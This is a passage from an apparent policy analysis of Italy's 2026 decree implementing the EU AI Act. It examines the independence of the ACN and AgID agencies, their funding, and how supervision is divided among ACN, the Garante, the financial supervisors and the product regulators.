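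The agencies must publish a summary of every fine on their websites, and note any appeal and its result. They leave out the names if publishing them would do disproportionate harm, endanger cybersecurity or damage a criminal investigation. Publication helps outsiders see whether ACN treats similar companies alike. It does less to address the critics' main worry, that ACN will drop a politically awkward case, because the draft does not require ACN to publish a decision to take no action.

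### The Prime Minister's remaining influence

The founding laws of the two agencies do not protect their directors general from removal or forbid ministers to intervene in a case. The decree was the obvious place to add such rules, but the draft's chapter on the agencies' powers contains none. Article 32 amends ACN's founding decree-law to add the new AI role and the income from AI fines, but it leaves the Prime Minister's power to appoint and remove the director general unchanged. The government could have added a fixed list of grounds for removal in one sentence of that article, and this omission is the strongest support for the critics in the draft.

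The decree largely answers the Commission's 2024 objection by giving the Garante supervision of high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes. The remaining dispute concerns the systems ACN supervises, such as recruitment software and customer-service chatbots.

For those systems, Article 15(3) of the draft gives the Prime Minister new influence over how ACN uses its inspection powers and adopts corrective measures. A regulation must set the rules for both, and the Prime Minister adopts it by decree, on ACN's proposal. Because the rules are general, they do not let the Prime Minister decide who gets inspected. ACN writes the first version, and such regulations normally go to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, for an opinion. But the article sets no deadline, so a Prime Minister who disliked the proposal could leave it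 unsigned. Until the regulation exists, a company could challenge an inspection on the ground that the rules for it are missing.

In its explanatory report, printed by the Senato della Repubblica, the government praises rules written by the authorities themselves as flexible, quick and technically sound. The draft accordingly lets AgID and the financial supervisors adopt their own implementing rules. ACN can write rules for some procedures, such as the handling of complaints, but not for inspections. The critics are right that this is a weakness, though a smaller one than the power of removal.

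The Coordination Committee also gains influence. Under Article 12, it can give "indirizzi unitari" (common guidance) on the cooperation agreements between authorities and on the guidelines they issue. ACN and AgID must tell the committee when they start negotiating certain agreements and when they sign them. The text does not extend this guidance to individual cases, and the heads of the two agencies outnumber the government's official on the committee. However, guidelines can affect the outcome of many cases in advance. If ACN's guidelines defined manipulation narrowly, for example, companies could rely on that definition for years. Article 12 therefore gives the critics some support, but it is weak evidence of political control over inspections.

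The committee has a more direct effect on companies through the regulatory sandbox. AgID and ACN run the sandbox through a joint working group, with equal numbers from each, which chooses the projects and monitors the tests. The committee sets the priorities and the order in which companies are selected, subject to a general aim of broad and equal access. Under the AI Act, a participating company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the tests. A government official thus helps decide which kinds of company get that protection first. Some political choice is reasonable in a scheme to promote innovation, but political decisions affect individual companies more directly here than anywhere else in the draft.

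Studio Cataldi's commentary is more favourable to the arrangement as a whole. It describes a coordinated system with several centres, in which the agencies' roles fit harmoniously with those of the independent authorities. The division of labour is clearer than it was in Law 132/2025, but this does not reduce the government's power over the directors general.

### Money and staff

The draft gives the agencies new work but no new public money, because Article 51 requires all the authorities to carry out the decree within their existing budgets. The Garante responded that its funding was already insufficient and that the clause would have to be accompanied by a full review of its budget. AgID and ACN are under the same restriction, although the AI Act requires authorities to have adequate resources. The government did find money to train teachers about social media and digital platforms, for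 which the same draft sets aside €100 million from an existing schools programme.

To make up for this, the draft lets the agencies use staff from other bodies. AgID can use Accredia's assessors, and ACN can rely on the Guardia di Finanza and the authorities that already inspect products. This is a sensible start, since Accredia's assessors already know how to audit a testing firm. It helps less with the skills listed in Article 70 of the AI Act, such as a deep understanding of AI and fundamental rights, which a tax inspector from the Guardia di Finanza is unlikely to have.

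The agencies will also get some income from enforcement. Revenue from their fines goes first to the state budget, and the finance ministry then passes it back to them, mainly to pay for their AI work. ACN can also charge companies for the cost of checking products that turn out to break the rules. The Prime Minister sets how these charges are calculated by decree, on ACN's proposal and with the finance minister's agreement. The draft allows ninety days for the decree, so it is due by 21 January 2027 if the final text kept that deadline.

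Revenue from fines partly weakens and partly supports the critics' case. It makes the agencies slightly less dependent on annual government grants, which should help their independence. It also gives them a financial reason to impose fines, which is awkward for authorities that must be impartial, although companies can challenge fines in court. The amounts will be hard to predict, so neither agency can safely rely on them to hire permanent inspectors. AgID will probably receive very little, because it mainly fines testing firms and Italy is unlikely to have many. If AgID needs more auditors, it will still have to request them in a budget that the government approves.

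## What was left to the Garante, the financial supervisors and product regulators

ACN supervises every AI system that the 2026 decree does not assign to another authority. The Garante supervises high-risk systems used in policing, border control, justice and elections, and the financial supervisors oversee a few of the high-risk systems used by banks and insurers. Studio Cataldi's commentary confirms that Articles 5 and 17 of the published decree divide supervision this way. For the more detailed rules, this section again relies on the June draft.

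### The dividing lines

Article 5 of the Italian government's draft makes the Garante responsible for the high-risk AI systems that Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves for a fully independent body. These include all the systems in points 6 to 8 of the Act's Annex III, which cover law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Garante is also responsible for the biometric systems in point 1, but only when they are used for those purposes.

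Which authority supervises a system therefore depends more on its purpose than on its technology. ACN supervises software that reads emotions on the faces of volunteers watching test commercials, but the Garante supervises the same software if border guards use it on travellers. Studio Cataldi describes the Garante's field as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice, which is too broad if taken literally.

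The financial supervisors are responsible only if a regulated financial firm is involved and the high-risk system is directly connected to a financial service. The AI Act does not define such firms, so the draft lists them. They include banks, insurers, investment firms, payment institutions, crypto-asset companies and the banking business of Poste Italiane, the postal company. According to the government's explanatory report, printed by the Senato della Repubblica, only two current high-risk uses qualify. The Bank of Italy is responsible for systems that assess people's creditworthiness (point 5(b)), and IVASS is responsible for systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance (point 5(c)).

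The draft makes CONSOB responsible for high-risk systems used in securities services, but Annex III does not list automated investment advice or trading. CONSOB will therefore have no systems to supervise unless the EU adds such a use, with one possible exception. When an investment firm lends a client money to buy shares, securities law governs the loan, so the wording of Article 5 suggests that CONSOB is responsible for the system that checks the client's credit. The explanatory report, however, assigns all creditworthiness systems to the Bank of Italy.

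| System | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool, even in a bank | ACN | High-risk, but not a financial service |
| Credit scoring by a bank | Bank of Italy | Point 5(b), used by a regulated firm |
| Credit scoring by a phone company | ACN | Point 5(b), but not a financial firm |
| Pricing of life or health insurance by an insurer | IVASS | Point 5(c), used by a regulated firm |
| Pricing of car insurance | ACN | Not on the high-risk list |
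| Face matching by the police | Garante | Biometrics used for law enforcement |
| Customer-service chatbot at a bank | ACN, with help from the Bank of Italy | Not high-risk |
| Lift with an AI safety component | ACN, jointly with the regulator for lifts | AI inside a regulated product |

Credit scoring can involve two authorities even when only banks use the system. Suppose a software company sells a scoring model to ten banks, and the model gives women lower scores than men with the same finances. The financial supervisors can use their AI Act powers only against financial firms. The Bank of Italy can therefore act against the ten banks, but only ACN can order the software company to correct the model. Unless the two authorities agree on what is wrong with the model, they could demand different things from the banks and the software company.

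By default, the AI Act leaves AI in regulated products, such as lifts, to the existing product regulator. A member state may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination, and Italy relies on this exception in Article 8 of the draft, which requires ACN and the product regulator to supervise these products together. This makes sense for a lift whose software decides when the doors may close, because the regulator knows about doors and brakes and ACN can examine the software. However, the manufacturer has to deal with both.

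### Sharing information and settling disputes

Article 7 of the draft requires AgID and all the market surveillance authorities, including the Garante, to sign agreements on sharing information and responding quickly to serious incidents. The authorities can exchange information otherwise covered by official secrecy, as long as they comply with data protection law. The other authorities report their fines to ACN, which passes the figures to the Commission every year. The article sets no deadline for the agreements, and until the authorities sign them, coordination will depend largely on informal contact.

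A product regulator must promptly inform ACN if it has reason to believe that a product it is checking contains AI. ACN can then work through the regulator's local offices instead of sending its own inspectors across the country, which is useful because ACN has no new funding.

If ACN and a product regulator disagree about who is responsible, the ministry for enterprise convenes a technical meeting of the bodies involved. The meeting can deal with a single case or a whole category of products. The explanatory report describes the meeting as a way to help resolve the conflict and mentions no power to impose a decision. The ministry also supervises some products, so it may be a party to the dispute it is trying to settle.

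This procedure does not cover disputes between ACN and the Garante or the financial supervisors. For example, a city's police might install cameras that count people in a square, and a later update might let the cameras recognise faces. The counting software probably falls to ACN and the face recognition to the Garante, but the two could disagree about when counting became recognition. The draft requires them to cooperate on systems that are not high-risk in the Garante's fields, but it has no procedure for resolving a deadlock. The Coordination Committee cannot easily resolve one, because the Garante has no seat on it and the draft leaves the Garante's powers untouched.

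### Complaints and fundamental rights

Article 18 of the draft lets customers of financial firms complain to an out-of-court ombudsman as well as to a market surveillance authority. Italy already has ombudsmen for disputes with banks, insurers and investment firms, and the draft extends their work to breaches involving the high-risk systems that the financial supervisors oversee. A customer who is refused a loan by a scoring system could take the case to the banking ombudsman, the Arbitro Bancario Finanziario. Its decisions are not legally binding, but it publishes the names of banks that ignore them.

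A customer refused an instalment plan by a phone company has no such option, even if the company uses the same scoring system. They can complain to ACN, which can investigate the company but does not settle the dispute. The ombudsman for investment disputes has no AI cases to hear under the current high-risk list, for the same reason that CONSOB has no systems to supervise.

Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that fight discrimination, obtain the documentation on a high-risk system when they need it for their own work. If the documents do not show whether the system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. An equality body that suspected a hiring tool of rejecting older applicants could get ACN to test it, even without technical staff of its own.

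The draft requires the market surveillance authorities to coordinate with these bodies but does not name the bodies. In its July opinion, the Garante noted that it would have to be one of them. This would matter most for systems under ACN, because it would give the Garante access to their documentation even where it does not supervise them under the AI Act.

### The Garante's opinion on the draft

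The Garante's favourable opinion, which it publicised on 29 July 2026, accepted the division of competence, including its own role under Article 74(8). Its four conditions were:

- The decree should let the Garante issue guidelines in its own fields, as the draft allows AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors to do.
- It should refer to the penalty procedure in the data protection code, including the rule on where the money from fines goes.
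- It should settle who is liable when the Garante certifies a police or border system as a notified body.
- It should involve the Garante in sandbox projects that use personal data.

One of the four conditions concerns liability. If the Garante wrongly approved a face-matching system and the police arrested the wrong person, someone might have to pay compensation. The AI Act allows either the state to take responsibility or the notified body to buy insurance. Stanzione, the Garante's president, told two Chamber committees in July that he preferred the state to take responsibility.

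The draft also does not exempt the Garante from AgID's power to audit and fine notified bodies. AgID probably could not use that power against the Garante, because the Act, not AgID, makes it a notified body. But an audit by a government agency would conflict with the independence that Article 74(8) requires, so the decree should rule it out.

The sandbox condition also affects companies, because a participant's protection from fines under the AI Act extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for those laws took an active part in supervising the project and gave guidance. A start-up could follow all of ACN's advice and still receive a data protection fine if nobody had involved the Garante. The Act already requires data protection authorities to be involved in projects that use personal data, so the Garante was asking Italy to restate an existing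 duty.

Article 40 of the draft forbids employers to leave decisions such as hiring and dismissal entirely to a machine. In its opinion, the Garante also proposed extending the ban to evaluations of workers that could significantly affect their jobs. The extension is sensible because a manager who dismisses the worker with the lowest automated score may be exercising little judgment.

The opinion did not bind the government, and it remains unconfirmed which of the four conditions the final decree met. If the government added the Garante to the article on guidelines, it should have stated that the Coordination Committee's common guidance does not apply to the Garante. Otherwise, a committee at the Prime Minister's office could appear to steer how an independent authority supervises the police.

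### How far the decree answers the Commission

Choosing the Garante for high-risk systems meets the Commission's 2024 objection on independence. Stanzione told the Chamber that the AI Act required this choice, which slightly overstates it, because Italy could have chosen another body that met the Act's conditions.

The decree leaves non-high-risk AI systems in these fields to ACN, in cooperation with the Garante. This is lawful because Article 74(8) covers only high-risk systems. The arrangement hardly matters for, say, a chatbot that helps people report a stolen bicycle to the police.

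The Garante's role is especially important for the AI Act's bans. The Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places except in a few serious situations, such as a search for a kidnapping victim. Legislative Decree 160/2026, the companion decree on liability and facial recognition, allows its use with judicial authorisation, according to NT+ Diritto. The Act also requires police to notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority (in Italy, the Garante) of each use. The judicial authorities check a single operation, whereas the Garante can look for faults in the system and patterns across many operations.

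Annex III covers biometric and police systems only "in so far as their use is permitted". On a literal reading, the Garante would supervise a police force that identifies people in real time with authorisation, but ACN would take over if the force did so illegally. The government's own agency would then investigate the more serious case. A court might well reject this reading because it defeats the purpose of Article 74(8), but one sentence in the decree would have removed the doubt. The problem is immediate because the bans, unlike the high-risk rules, already apply.

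The Garante still has its data protection powers over the police. In 2021 it rejected the interior ministry's plan for a live face recognition system, SARI Real Time, because no law provided an adequate basis for it. Dosi's *AI Act, il Garante Privacy interviene sui decreti attuativi* (2026) reports that the Garante asked for stronger safeguards on police use of biometrics in July 2026.

Funding is another reason to call the answer partial. The directive on police data, which sets the independence conditions, also requires supervisory authorities to have the resources they need. Stanzione described a dramatic mismatch between the Garante's growing duties and its staff, which he called very small even compared with those of its counterparts in other member states. A regulator has an interest in saying it is understaffed, but the decree does give the Garante new work without new funds. Certifying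 a police system takes engineers, and an authority without them may be slow even if it is independent.

### When ACN and the Garante both have a case

Data protection law applies to every AI system that processes personal data, whichever authority supervises it under the AI Act. Article 4 of Law 132/2025 confirms that AI uses of personal data must follow EU and Italian privacy rules. The Garante therefore has authority over the use of personal data in much of what ACN supervises.

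The Garante acted on AI before the AI Act's authorities started work. At the beginning of 2025, it restricted two Chinese companies' processing of Italian users' data through the chatbot DeepSeek, according to its account of the year (Garante Privacy, 2026). It also opened an inquiry after complaints about deepfakes and found many platforms that let people generate recordings and images using someone else's voice or appearance.

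The risk of double proceedings is greatest for systems used to assess people. An employer might let a hiring tool reject applicants without human review and never tell them that the decision was automated. From December 2027 ACN could fine the employer for misusing a high-risk system. The Garante could already fine it for unlawful automated decisions and for failing to inform the applicants. The employer would have to explain the same software to two authorities, and a favourable finding from one would not bind the other.

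The Garante could fine an employer much more than ACN could. Data protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for such breaches, while the draft decree's maximum is €1 million or 0.5%.

In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws if the rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty is proportionate. The AI Act also requires an authority setting a fine to consider fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct. Italy's draft requires ACN and the Garante to share information, but it does not specify which goes first or whether one should wait for the other. Their agreement should settle this before the high-risk rules start, because a company fined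 twice could otherwise argue that the coordination was inadequate.

Stanzione told the Chamber that giving the Garante the general role would have simplified matters and reduced administrative burdens. He is right about hiring tools, because a single authority could have examined the software once under both laws.

The overlap also offers some protection against political pressure. If ACN dropped a case against an employer with friends in government, a rejected applicant could still go to the Garante, which ministers cannot direct. This safeguard depends on the use of personal data, so the Garante would usually have no power to step in if ACN ignored a dangerous fault in the AI that controls a water supply.
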